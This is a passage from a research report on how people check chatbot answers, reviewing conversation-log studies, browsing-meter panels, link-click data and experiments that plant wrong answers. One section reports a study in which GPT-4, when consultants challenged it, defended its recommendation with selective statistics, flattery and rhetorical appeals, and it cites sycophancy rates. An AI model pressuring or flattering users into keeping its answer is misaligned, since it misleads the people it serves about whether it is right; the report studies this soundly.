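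They also measured overreliance, which they defined as an answer giving guidance without a suitable disclaimer or a referral to a professional. This happened in 21% of answers to analytical questions and 7% of answers to factual ones. The data don't show whether anybody relied on those answers. The results for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) are harder to interpret. According to the text, search reduced it, but the failure rate in the results table rises from 9% to 19%, so one of the two must be a mistake.

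### What the companies have published

Most studies by chatbot companies count topics and tasks. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares their methods. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, GPT-5 mini matched about a million conversations to a standard list of work activities. Anthropic used a language model to do something similar with about a million conversations, and Microsoft did so with about 200,000.

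Karnam and colleagues report that the OpenAI study found most conversations fall under practical guidance, information seeking or writing, with non-work use growing faster than work use. The study also estimated that 10% of the world's population was using ChatGPT by July 2025. The problem could therefore be large, but the study's categories don't match those in *WILDSEEK*, which treats advice seeking as a kind of information seeking. As a result, OpenAI's "information seeking" share understates the share of people looking things up.

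Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring how people check AI answers. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for 11 behaviours in each of 9,830 conversations with several exchanges, all from one week in January 2026.

| Behaviour | All conversations | Claude made a document, code or similar | It didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| User checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
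| User questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| User notices that Claude may lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

People questioned Claude less when it had made something for them. This could be because a polished document looks finished, but Anthropic also points out that people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague, which a chat log can't record.

The 8.7% needs adjusting both up and down. If, for illustration, only 40% of these conversations sought information and all the checks were in them, the rate among them would be about 22%. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the worked example, the corrected overall rate would be (0.087 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4.9%. With a specificity of 91%, false alarms alone could account for the whole 8.7%. Anthropic reports that the rates were stable across days and languages, which is reassuring about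 the sampling, but a model that consistently misread follow-up questions could also produce stable rates.

The study also found that users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they built on earlier replies, and in 3.2% of the others. These figures only weakly support Anthropic's suggestion that people who want better results should stay in the conversation, though the advice may be good. Someone who questions an answer is already building on it, and a longer conversation gives users more chances to show any kind of behaviour.

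Shao and colleagues studied how people treat Claude's output and whether this changes with the stakes. They used a model to sort conversations into four tiers, from ephemeral to high-stakes. Using the output unchanged was the main behaviour in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones. High-stakes conversations were also longer, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones. They conclude that people engage more as the stakes rise.

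This fits what people told CNTI's interviewers, but the measure of stakes is flawed for the questions this report covers. It rates a task from 0 to 3 by whether errors are reversible, who else would see them, and how much damage they could do. Legal and financial guidance scored 2.14, while personal health and lifestyle guidance scored 1.19, slightly below creative writing. A private question about painkillers looks low-stakes unless the person mentions a kidney problem. People also reveal more about their situation in longer chats, which gives the model more evidence of high stakes, so part of the link between stakes and length may come from the labelling.

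The label "used unchanged" is also a guess, because the log shows only that the person didn't ask for changes. Shao and colleagues note that people may edit the text after leaving the chat, which would make the true share lower. But some people who reworked a draft at length in the chat will have pasted in the final version without reading it, and none of the labels capture this.

### Arguing with the chatbot

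Logs are most useful when people check an answer inside the chat, because they record both sides of the exchange. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick, examined what happened when management consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged GPT-4. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan business school, explains that the consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

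When consultants asked for justification or pointed out inconsistencies, GPT-4 mostly defended its recommendation. It first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After that it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Interviews would not have shown this, because a consultant who gave in could truthfully say they had questioned the answer several times.

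For the risk formula, this means a person can honestly try to check an answer and become more confident in an error. The coding scheme would record the check as "asked the same AI again" and its result as confirming the answer. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which is sensible however the chatbot responds when pressed.

The size of the effect is unclear. Walsh puts the number of consultants at 72, but the abstract of *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts it at 244. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them challenged the model. Neither figure shows how often a challenge to a wrong answer led to a correction, which is needed to estimate the survival term. The blogger Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If the model's recommendation was defensible, it was reasonable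 for the model to defend it.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with a current model. The nearest recent evidence comes from *WILDSEEK* and Anthropic's pilot. *WILDSEEK* tested 2026 models for sycophancy, but only in their replies to single questions, before anyone had objected. In early results from the pilot, researchers at Oxford found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as pushback from users, but this doesn't show how Claude responded to the pushback.

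A newer model could also fail in the opposite way, by changing its answer whenever a user objects. A developer could test for both failures by challenging a large set of answers that experts have already marked right or wrong. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and when the user asks "are you sure?" the model changes 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It then changes 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about three quarters of the changes are to right answers, and a person who sees the chatbot change its answer learns fairly little. If it keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 5% to 2.3%. This modest gain disappears if the model keeps wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

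Log researchers also need to record what kind of question people ask. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations, argues for counting requests for evidence separately from challenges to a claim, because people repeat the two in different patterns. Someone who asks "Where did you get that?" still has to open the source, while someone who writes "That's wrong, my tablets are diuretics" has already compared the answer with something they know. The same study warns against assuming that people who stop asking are satisfied, since they may just be tired of arguing.

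Follow-up messages are a poor sign that people are checking answers, and they are becoming a worse one. Newer chatbots often end an answer with a suggestion, such as an offer to draw up a plan. In InVivoGPT, the share of conversations in which the person took up at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. A researcher who counted every follow-up as engagement would conclude that people were becoming more critical, when many were only accepting the chatbot's suggestions.

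### What happens outside the chat

The checks that logs can record are among the least common. In the survey *When Should I Trust This?*, the most common ways of checking were looking online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other internet users had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom.

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* also shows that the best checkers may leave no trace of their checking in conversation logs. An AI interviewer asked 129 people taking Anthropic's courses about recent work they had done with Claude, and 51% described checking it against something outside the conversation, such as documents, tests, a colleague or another AI. They were keen, experienced users describing work they had chosen to talk about, so the 51% isn't a rate for the public. It also isn't comparable with the 8.7% from the logs, which is a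 share of conversations, not people. Interviewees mentioned lack of expertise as a barrier to checking most often, ahead of lack of time. Logs don't show this barrier either, because an expert and a beginner can both accept an answer without typing another word.

Logs show the work task only if people mention it. They do so fairly often, judging by the 51% of health conversations in InVivoGPT that contained personal data, although a health condition or a partner's name isn't the same as a purpose. A log may also omit facts that the chatbot had. Donors could choose whether to share uploaded files, so a photo of a tablet box might be missing from the data. A coder would then wrongly conclude that the person hadn't told the chatbot which tablets they meant.

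Chatbot logs record almost nothing of what people do after a conversation, though researchers can recover some of it by linking the logs to browsing records or by watching people work.

Data donation offers another way, because the researchers know who the donors are and can question them. Karnam and colleagues surveyed their donors about what they used ChatGPT for, and a similar study could ask what each person did after a particular answer. It would have to ask soon after the answer, because the donors' histories cover about 714 days on average and few people remember what they did about a rash two years ago. Restricting the questions to the past week would leave fewer cases than the size of the dataset suggests. With 461 conversations per person, 10.1% of them about health, 300 donors would have had roughly 140 health conversations in a week. If 5% of the answers were wrong, about seven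 of those conversations would include a wrong answer.

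## Linking chatbot use to browsing records

A conversation log ends when the person leaves the chat, so it can't show a page about drug interactions that they open half an hour later. Some market research panels can fill this gap because their members agree to install a meter, software that records the pages they visit and, in some panels, the times of their exchanges with chatbots. When both are recorded on the same timeline, a researcher can see which pages somebody visited before asking a question and after getting the answer.

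### From two records to one list

Iannelli and Ai used a panel of this kind in the US and Britain in February 2026. The meter recorded every page that a member's browser showed, with the time and the site's domain. It also recorded every prompt and response on the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers then built sessions in five steps:

1. They removed visits to the chatbots' own pages, which would have counted each exchange twice.
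2. They labelled the other pages as searches or content pages, using a list of exact addresses such as www.google.com. Counting everything on google.com and yahoo.com as a search would have swept in email, documents and calendars.
3. They merged each person's prompts, responses and pages into one list, in order of time.
4. They started a new session wherever the list had a pause of 30 minutes.
5. They sorted every session that included a chatbot by where the web pages fell around it.

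The meter misses anything people do in a chatbot's phone app. It also records chatbots that aren't on the researchers' list, such as Grok and DeepSeek, as ordinary websites, so someone who asks Grok whether ChatGPT was right appears to have checked the answer on an ordinary website.

Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, call the general problem tracking undercoverage, which is researchers' failure to capture all the devices and browsers a person uses. The remedies the University of Oxford lists include asking people in a survey what else they use and encouraging them to install the meter on every device. Both matter for questions about medicines, because someone at the bathroom cabinet is more likely to be holding a phone than a laptop.

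Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in AI search, and they withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive. It can be roughly estimated from the published intervals. One of the main shares is 34.1%, with a 95% interval from 33.5% to 34.7%. An interval that narrow would require about 24,000 people if each person's sessions were all of one kind, and fewer if most people had a mix. The panel therefore probably has thousands of members, which is plenty. But its members chose to join, and the researchers describe them as "AI-forward", so they may not behave like the public.

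### Four types of session

The four types depend only on the order of events. For comparison, Iannelli and Ai applied the same rules to sessions in which the same people searched but didn't use a chatbot.

| Where the other pages fall | Chatbot sessions | Search sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (contained) | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards (AI-first or search-first) | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand (AI-last or search-last) | 18.3% | 9.2% |
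| On both sides or in between (interleaved) | 37.1% | 53.5% |

These shares are user-weighted, so every person counts equally. When the researchers weighted by session instead, 37.8% of chatbot sessions were contained, so heavy users' sessions were contained slightly more often than other people's.

Among people who had both types of session, the contained share was 13 percentage points higher for chatbots than for searches. This doesn't show that chatbots keep people away from the web, because people bring different needs to each. Someone who wants a cover letter rewritten, for example, has no need to open a web page afterwards. Google also answered some of the searches with an AI summary on the results page, which probably raised the contained share for searches and narrowed the gap.

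Content pages also tended to come at different points in the two kinds of session. In search sessions, they came after the last search more often (60.2%) than before the first (46.7%). In chatbot sessions, they came before the first prompt more often (45.5%) than after the last response (38.9%). Both patterns held again in March. The chatbot pattern was much weaker in the US, where the difference was 1.9 points, than in Britain, where it was 10.3 points.

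The pages people read before asking a chatbot a question could affect how they check its answer. If the pages were about the same subject, people can compare the answer with what they read, and may even be using the chatbot to check the pages. The records can't show whether this happened, because they contain no chat text or full page addresses.

### How long a pause ends a session

Suppose someone searches for "ibuprofen blood pressure" at 10:00, asks a chatbot at 10:12 and gets an answer at 10:13. At 10:50, just before taking the tablets, they open the health service's official page on ibuprofen. The longest gap is the 37 minutes between getting the answer and opening that page.

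| Pause that starts a new session | Resulting sessions | Type of the chatbot session |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10:00 to 10:13, and 10:50 on its own | AI-last |
| 60 minutes | 10:00 to 10:50 | Interleaved |

The 30-minute rule puts the only visit that could be a check in a session without a chatbot, so the analysis of chatbot sessions leaves it out. The person then seems to have read something, asked the chatbot and stopped. Without the search at 10:00, the session would be classified as "contained" under the 30-minute rule and "AI-first" under the 60-minute rule.

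Iannelli and Ai repeated their analysis with three pauses. These shares are session-weighted:

| Pause | Contained | AI-first | AI-last | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 46.9% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 29.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.8% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 37.3% |
| 60 minutes | 29.2% | 9.0% | 14.9% | 46.9% |

The contained share falls by almost 18 points as the pause grows from 15 to 60 minutes, and the interleaved share rises by about as much. The AI-first and AI-last shares hardly change, even though some sessions move into and out of them. With a longer pause, some contained sessions gain a page on one side and become AI-first or AI-last, while some AI-last sessions, like the one in the example, gain a page on the other side and become interleaved.

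People opened a web page within 30 minutes after 39.7% of chatbot sessions and within an hour after 50.5%, so in about 11% of sessions the next page came between 30 and 60 minutes later. The share rose steadily, with no natural break at 30 minutes. It reached 90.5% by the end of a day, but by then most of the pages would have had nothing to do with the question. Allowing a longer gap between the session and the next page captures more late checks but also more unrelated browsing.

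The pause should therefore depend on how long people typically wait before using an answer, and a study should report its results for several pause lengths. Grouping events by meaning as well as time would be better, but it requires the text.

Containment varied even more by country than by the length of the pause. With the pause at 30 minutes, 50.9% of chatbot sessions were contained in the US and 20.7% in Britain (user-weighted). Missing web pages don't obviously explain the gap, because search sessions were contained about equally often in the two countries (21.6% and 17.9%). Gemini sessions were contained more often than ChatGPT sessions (48.8% against 27.3%), so a different mix of chatbots could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because the US figure is above Gemini's and the British figure is below ChatGPT's. The rest may come from differences in the panels or in what people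 use chatbots for. A team that planned a British study around the US figure would overestimate the share of sessions that end inside the chat by more than a factor of two.

The contained share also varied with the number of days on which the meter recorded browsing. It was 37.7% among people with at least one recorded day in the month and 26.7% among those with records for all 28 days. Fuller records probably show more of what people do around a chat, although people who browse every day may also use chatbots differently.

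### Journeys that last for days

A half-hour cutoff between sessions splits a larger task, such as planning a holiday, into many pieces. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a much longer cutoff for customers of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, which has its own AI assistant. They grouped a customer's logins into one journey unless at least 48 hours passed between them. They also split a journey between two logins with orders if those logins were more than four hours apart.

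Of the journeys that included a chat with the assistant, 42% had no hotel search, 31% had chats and searches interleaved, 15% had all the chats first and 12% had all the searches first. Among journeys with both, 53% were interleaved. Yan and colleagues point out that this partly depends on the number of chats and searches, because a journey with one of each can't be interleaved. Interleaved journeys averaged about 150 hotel searches, while those with all the chats or all the searches first averaged between 21 and 24. Within single logins, interleaving was less common but still the most common pattern, which fits the effect of the pause in Iannelli and Ai's data.

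The 42% figure is based only on hotel searches, and just 7% of the chats in those journeys were about hotels. Most were about things like attractions and transport, and customers wouldn't check those answers by searching for a hotel. The figure therefore isn't the share of customers who trusted the assistant enough not to search.

Ctrip's records have the big advantage of including what people bought. Customers placed an order in 43% of the interleaved journeys and 18% of the journeys without a hotel search. Orders also tended to match the subject of the chat. For example, hotel orders clustered just after chats about hotels. A panel that records only page visits would miss most of this. But Ctrip's records don't cover other websites, so they can't distinguish a customer who looked up the hotel on a review site before booking from one who relied only on the assistant.

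### Clicks on cited links

When someone follows a link, the browser usually sends the new site the address of the previous one. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used this information to count how often people went from ChatGPT to another website. The data cover desktop computers in US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of almost 62 million Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded click from it during the ten months.

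Unlike Iannelli and Ai, Shi and colleagues defined sessions separately for each conversation, starting a new session when more than an hour passed before the person loaded that conversation again. With this definition, the length of the pause hardly matters. Cutting it to 30 minutes gives 4.9% more sessions and changes the share of sessions with a click only a little.

The comparison with Google is uneven because a ChatGPT session can contain many questions and some ChatGPT answers have no links to follow. The rate per message was even lower. People followed a link after 1.3% of messages in July 2025, the only month with good message data. The rate also varied with what people were doing. They followed a link in 13.6% of sessions when most of the surrounding browsing was on technical sites for developers, and the rate was among the lowest when most of it was on reference sites.

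A missing click could mean that the answer was good enough, that the person gave up, that they checked the answer another way, or that the browser didn't pass on where they had come from. The visit to the official page at 10:50 would count as a click only if the person followed a link in the answer, not if they typed the address or searched for it.

The same study found that households ran more conventional searches in the first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use, but about 39% fewer than before by weeks 20 to 30. The drop could mean that people checked ChatGPT's answers less often, or just that they took fewer questions to Google. Households chose when to start, perhaps because of a new job or project, so the study can't show that ChatGPT caused the fall.

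Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, need separate studies because the answer appears on the search page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025.

| What people did next | Search page with a summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
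| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew Research Center counted a browsing session as over once the person had left the browser for five seconds. Some of those people may have gone on to check the answer offline, for example in the leaflet from an ibuprofen packet. Pew also reran the searches in April to find out which ones had produced an AI summary. A few of those labels are probably wrong, because the results may have changed since the original searches.

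People get summaries mostly for longer searches and questions, which could explain the difference in clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, therefore reanalysed the data with a statistical model that accounts for search type and each person's habits. The differences remained, but the published coefficients suggest that they are smaller for the searches that most resemble questions to a chatbot. When a summary appears for a two-word search, the odds of a click are about half as high and the odds of ending the session are 60% higher. For a seven-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds of a click are about a quarter lower and the odds of ending the session are 30% higher. Some of the model terms behind the figures for the seven-word question are uncertain.

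The newest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in January and February 2026. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US and used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from some of them for two weeks. Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches, compared with 18% in Pew's earlier data. When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people from whom the extension hid it. Seeing the summary cut clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% according to *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, which summarises the same experiment. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches.

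The experiment shows that summaries cause people to visit fewer websites, which Pew's data could not show, but it doesn't show that summaries cause people to check answers less. People who see no summary usually click a result to get an answer, while people who have read one may click to check it. So the 0.23 clicks that disappeared were probably mostly attempts to find an answer rather than check one.

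### Page visits as evidence of checking

In the example, the visit to the official page at 10:50 may not be a deferred check, though it looks like a clear one. The person may have already accepted the answer and opened the page to find out how many tablets to take, or they may have been looking for something else on the site. In Shi and colleagues' data, where a "household" is one computer, the reader could even be somebody else. And if the person did open the page to check, they might not have found the paragraph about water tablets.

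The lack of a visit is just as hard to interpret. The person may have read a leaflet or asked a pharmacist, which neither meters nor conversation logs record. They could also have looked the drug up on a phone without a meter, recognised the answer as correct, or distrusted it and ignored it. Some people question the chatbot itself, which leaves no page visit either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* sorted 489,283 replies to chatbots into accepting, checking and challenging, and found that checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. Over half of Iannelli and Ai's contained sessions had more than one response, so people could have questioned the chatbot in them.

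A calculation shows how little a page visit reveals by itself. Take 1,000 chatbot sessions. By Iannelli and Ai's figures, the person opens some web page within an hour after 505 of them. Suppose that people check the answer in 150 sessions, and that in 100 of these the check is a page they open within that hour. (The 150 and the 100 are invented.)

| | Checked | Didn't check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
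| Opened a page within an hour | 100 | 405 | 505 |
| Opened no page | 50 | 445 | 495 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 20% of the sessions followed by a page visit involved a check, compared with 10% of the sessions with no later visit. Counting every later visit as a check would give a rate of 50.5% instead of 15%. Iannelli and Ai rightly decline to infer a check from a later visit.

A narrower rule would do better. If the researcher knows that the question was about ibuprofen, a visit to a health service's page on ibuprofen an hour later is fairly good evidence of a check. But this rule requires at least the subject of the chat and the full address of the page, and it would still miss the 50 checks that left no page visit in the browsing records.

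### Asking people and reading a sample

The most direct remedy is to have the meter trigger a short pop-up question. If someone visits a page after reading a chatbot answer, the question could be, "What were you hoping to find on this page?" If they don't, the pop-up could appear an hour later with the question, "What have you done about this since you read the answer?" Neither question mentions checking. Cases with no page visit are easy to forget, but without them the study would miss checks that people made with a leaflet or a phone call.

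People seem willing to answer surveys triggered by their online behavior. In *Willingness to participate in in-the-moment surveys triggered by online behaviors* (Ochoa and Revilla, 2022), between 69% and 95% of members of metered panels said they would take part, depending on what researchers offered them. But collecting responses can be slow. In *Researching the Moment of Truth* (Ochoa, 2025), panel members in Spain received a survey when the meter detected that they had applied for a job online, and it took 207 days to get 177 usable answers. Another 105 people said they hadn't applied for a job, so about a third of the 303 responses came from false alarms, and 21 people answered more than 48 hours late. People use chatbots far more often than they apply for jobs, so a study of how they check chatbot answers should collect responses much faster, though it will have false alarms too.

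Ochoa also gave a conventional survey to people who had applied for a job in the previous six months. Those who answered soon after applying wrote longer and more detailed replies to open questions. The two groups differed less than expected in how many people said they couldn't remember, but their answers about their applications differed a lot. Ochoa suggests that people aren't fully aware of what they have forgotten. If so, someone asked a month later how they checked a chatbot's answer may give a confident but wrong account.

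Suppose a team gets 200 answers about sessions followed by a page and 200 about sessions with no page, each from a different person. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second had checked, the overall rate would be:

0.505 × 20% + 0.495 × 10% = 15%

The 95% interval would run from about 11.5% to 18.5%, so 400 short answers would be enough to get a usable checking rate from a large browsing record. The team would need a separate sample for each country, given the difference between the US and Britain.

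The alternative is a content sample, in which some panel members agree to let researchers read their chats and see the full addresses of the pages they opened afterwards, for a limited period. Two coders then decide whether each page was about the same subject and whether it contained the claim that mattered. This can show that a person reached the right page but missed the warning, which they can't report themselves because they don't know they missed it. But coders can't see why someone opened a page, and they have no record of the leaflet. A pop-up can capture both, so it makes sense to use the two methods on the same sessions where people agree to it.

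Pop-ups can change people's behavior, as diary questions do, so the team should send each person only one or two and start people in different weeks. It can then compare the browsing of people who have already had a pop-up with that of people still waiting for their first.

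## Experiments that give people wrong answers

Pop-up questions can show how often people check answers, but everyday use produces too few wrong answers to measure how often those checks catch errors. Researchers can instead give people wrong answers in an experiment. Yazan and colleagues showed 199 people a total of 597 wrong answers. If 5% of everyday answers were wrong, experts would have to grade about 12,000 of them to find as many.

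In everyday use, chatbots tend to make more mistakes on hard questions, and people may check the answers to those questions more often. Differences in how people treat right and wrong answers may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of the questions. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly giving people either a right or a wrong answer to the same question.

### Building the experiment

Questions with known answers are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that chatbots had answered badly on a public testing site, but newer models got most of them right, so the team wrote five of its six questions itself. One asks in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The team counted 2009 (France) as right and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but concedes in an appendix that 2000 would be right under a looser reading. Participants did worst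 on that question, and some of the answers marked wrong are arguably right. In a study about medicines, two pharmacists should answer every question separately, and the researchers should drop any on which they disagree.

Wrong replies should look like right ones. Yazan and colleagues generated both with the same chatbot, then removed a few words and links to make their structure similar. Half of the replies were wrong, far more than people encounter in real life. Someone who catches two errors early may distrust the rest. One wrong reply in ten would be more realistic, but with ten questions per person, the team would need 600 people to collect 600 responses to wrong replies.

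Participants should have the whole web open, so they can check answers as they would at home, while software logs the pages they visit. Most experiments don't log this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) classified 18 studies of how people use AI advice. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they verified anything.

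Experiments should also let people decline to answer, just as the person at the medicine cabinet can take nothing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about small visual details in films that the chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without a chatbot declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask one. An experiment that requires an answer would miss this effect.

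The analysis has to treat right and wrong replies separately. In this invented example, two groups each see 100 right replies and 100 wrong ones:

| | Trusting group | Wary group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the right reply | 85 | 65 |
| Accepted the wrong reply | 50 | 30 |
| Found the right answer despite a wrong reply | 30 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 57.5% | 57.5% |

Both groups are equally accurate overall, but the trusting group accepts 50% of the chatbot's wrong replies and the wary group accepts 30%. The wary group also rejects 35 right replies, while the trusting group rejects 15. A third group without a chatbot would show how many people choose the wrong option unaided. If 12 in 100 do, the chatbot accounts for only 38 of the trusting group's 50 errors.

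After the experiment, the team has to tell participants what it did, or they will go home with false beliefs. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, told participants at the end that the assistant might have given them false information. Listing each false reply beside the right answer would be better. But no debriefing would excuse giving someone a wrong answer about a drug they are about to take. Experiments therefore can't directly test the most dangerous episodes, and a team would instead have to ask people to decide on behalf of a character in a story.

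### Six questions, three wrong replies

Yazan and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question page already showed a chatbot's reply with links to its sources. For the man-eater question, the correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and India, and the wrong reply was the mosquito, which kills by spreading disease rather than by eating people. Participants could chat further, press a button for Google results or go to any other site, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they opened. Besides their hourly pay, they received £0.10 a question, which the team describes in one place as a payment for answering and in another as a reward for accuracy.

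Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites (those without AI) on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and only 54 did so on some but not all. People were no more likely to check a reply on an ordinary website when it was wrong than when it was right.

Participants also mostly ignored the chatbot's links and ran their own searches when they wanted to check an answer. The chatbot's links made up about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited, or roughly 20 of 2,000 visits. That is fewer than two visits for every 100 replies, close to the rate at which ChatGPT users follow links in browsing records.

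Most people did the same thing every time, and the published counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.75 between two answers by the same person. The formula used for diaries gives a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.75, so the 1,194 answers are equivalent to about 250 independent ones. Yazan and colleagues accounted for this correlation by using a statistical model with a separate baseline for each person and each question.

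In that model, trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking, and people with more trust visited fewer outside sources. The team calls this prior trust, but measured it after the task. Somebody who has just looked up six answers and found three of them wrong has good reason to report less trust, so checking may have lowered trust as well as low trust leading to more checking. Checking may also have influenced people's opinion that a question was too hard for the chatbot, which they too gave after answering.

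The result about warmth doesn't have this weakness, because the experiment assigned chatbots at random. Half of the participants saw replies that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. The warm style doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong reply. For an average person on a typical question, the published coefficients imply that agreement rose from about 35% to 53%, though given the uncertainty in the effect, the figure for the warm chatbot could be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The effect on right replies was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth probably makes people agree more in general. If 95% of a chatbot's replies are right, a warmer style could raise people's overall accuracy while also leading them to accept more wrong replies.

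Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate. The team had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the wrong reply, so a quick search could easily turn up a page with the same error. This is a fair test for hard questions, where chatbots and websites often make the same mistakes, but it understates how useful checking is for something like a dose printed on a leaflet. People who consulted other AI tools did better, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI than usual, so the advantage may come from differences between the people who consult other AI tools and those who don't, rather than from consulting them.

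The sample is skewed towards careful behaviour in two ways. Most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension. The team also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished within five minutes, treating this as a sign of low effort. That is normal practice, but those people also behave like the users most at risk, so the results need to be reported both with and without them, as in a diary study.

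### Habit or task

Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person. Visani Scozzi and colleagues' observations of academics suggest that it depends on the type of task, among other things. CNTI's interviewees said they checked more when the stakes were high, and 38.9% of the people surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* named high stakes as a reason to check.

The experiment could reveal little about how context affects checking, because all six questions were trivia with the same tiny reward and nothing depended on the answers. The model showed no variation in checking between questions, but questions this similar were unlikely to produce any. People also answered all six in one sitting. Someone who decides at the start to look everything up will probably keep doing so for 20 minutes, so consistent checking could reflect a plan for that session instead of a habit.

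Participants' own accounts don't settle whether they checked selectively. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 said they always checked, 51 didn't mention checking, and 115 said it depended, for example on whether the answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people varied in their use of ordinary websites, so at least 61 of those 115 either visited them every time or never did. Some of these people may have varied in other ways, such as by asking the chatbot a further question. Others probably believe they check selectively when they don't.

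Marcoccia and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of stakes. In three of their experiments, a random half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. In two of the experiments, people could choose whether to ask the chatbot. Those with money at stake asked it about 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for the others. In the third, the chatbot's advice appeared automatically, and the stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. Even ten cents per question changed how people treated AI advice, although they still did far worse than people without it. The experiments measured how often people asked for advice and followed it, not whether they checked it, and each person saw only one level of stakes.

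Money is also a poor substitute for a health risk. *Incentive-Tuning (2026)* reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI and found that 36 stated a purpose for using incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. The incentives were mainly bonuses. The subject of the question might matter more, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that had varied it within one design. *When Should I Trust This?* has since compared gardening, physics and medicine, and people trusted the medical replies slightly less than the others. However, they were judging a screenshot and could not check anything.

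To settle the question, an experiment would give the same people both kinds of task. Each person could answer four trivia questions and four questions about which painkiller a relative in a story should take. Each set would contain one planted error, and people could use the web. Half of the people would do the trivia first. The team would repeat the experiment with new questions two weeks later, and calculate how much the average checking rate differs between trivia and medicine questions and how strongly a person's rate on one predicts their rate on the other.

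If the average rate of checking is about the same for trivia and medicines, and the same people check both times, checking is a habit. If the average rises sharply for medicines and a person's behaviour on trivia barely predicts their behaviour on medicines, checking depends on the task. The most likely result is probably a mixture, in which everyone checks medicines somewhat more but the people who never check trivia remain the least careful. If checking is mostly habit, a cheap trivia experiment can identify the people at risk, and a team can apply its results to medicines with a modest correction. If it depends on the task, every group of tasks needs its own experiment.

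### Wrong answers beside the video

People sometimes fail to check AI answers because checking is a lot of work. Møller and colleagues made it much easier. Their 917 participants answered questions about news and history videos that were on the same screen as the chat. Some videos lasted less than a minute and others between one and five minutes. A control group had only the videos, a second group also had a helpful AI assistant, and a third had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds of three questions and then gave false answers in the last round.

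In the last round, up to 51.3% of people accepted the false answers without checking the video, though this figure is probably a share of answers, like the study's other figures on behaviour. When people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, only about 20% of their answers were right. For the longer videos, the published figures imply that about 56% of all final answers in that round were wrong. The assistant didn't cause all of these errors, since people in the control group who had watched the right part still got 14% wrong.

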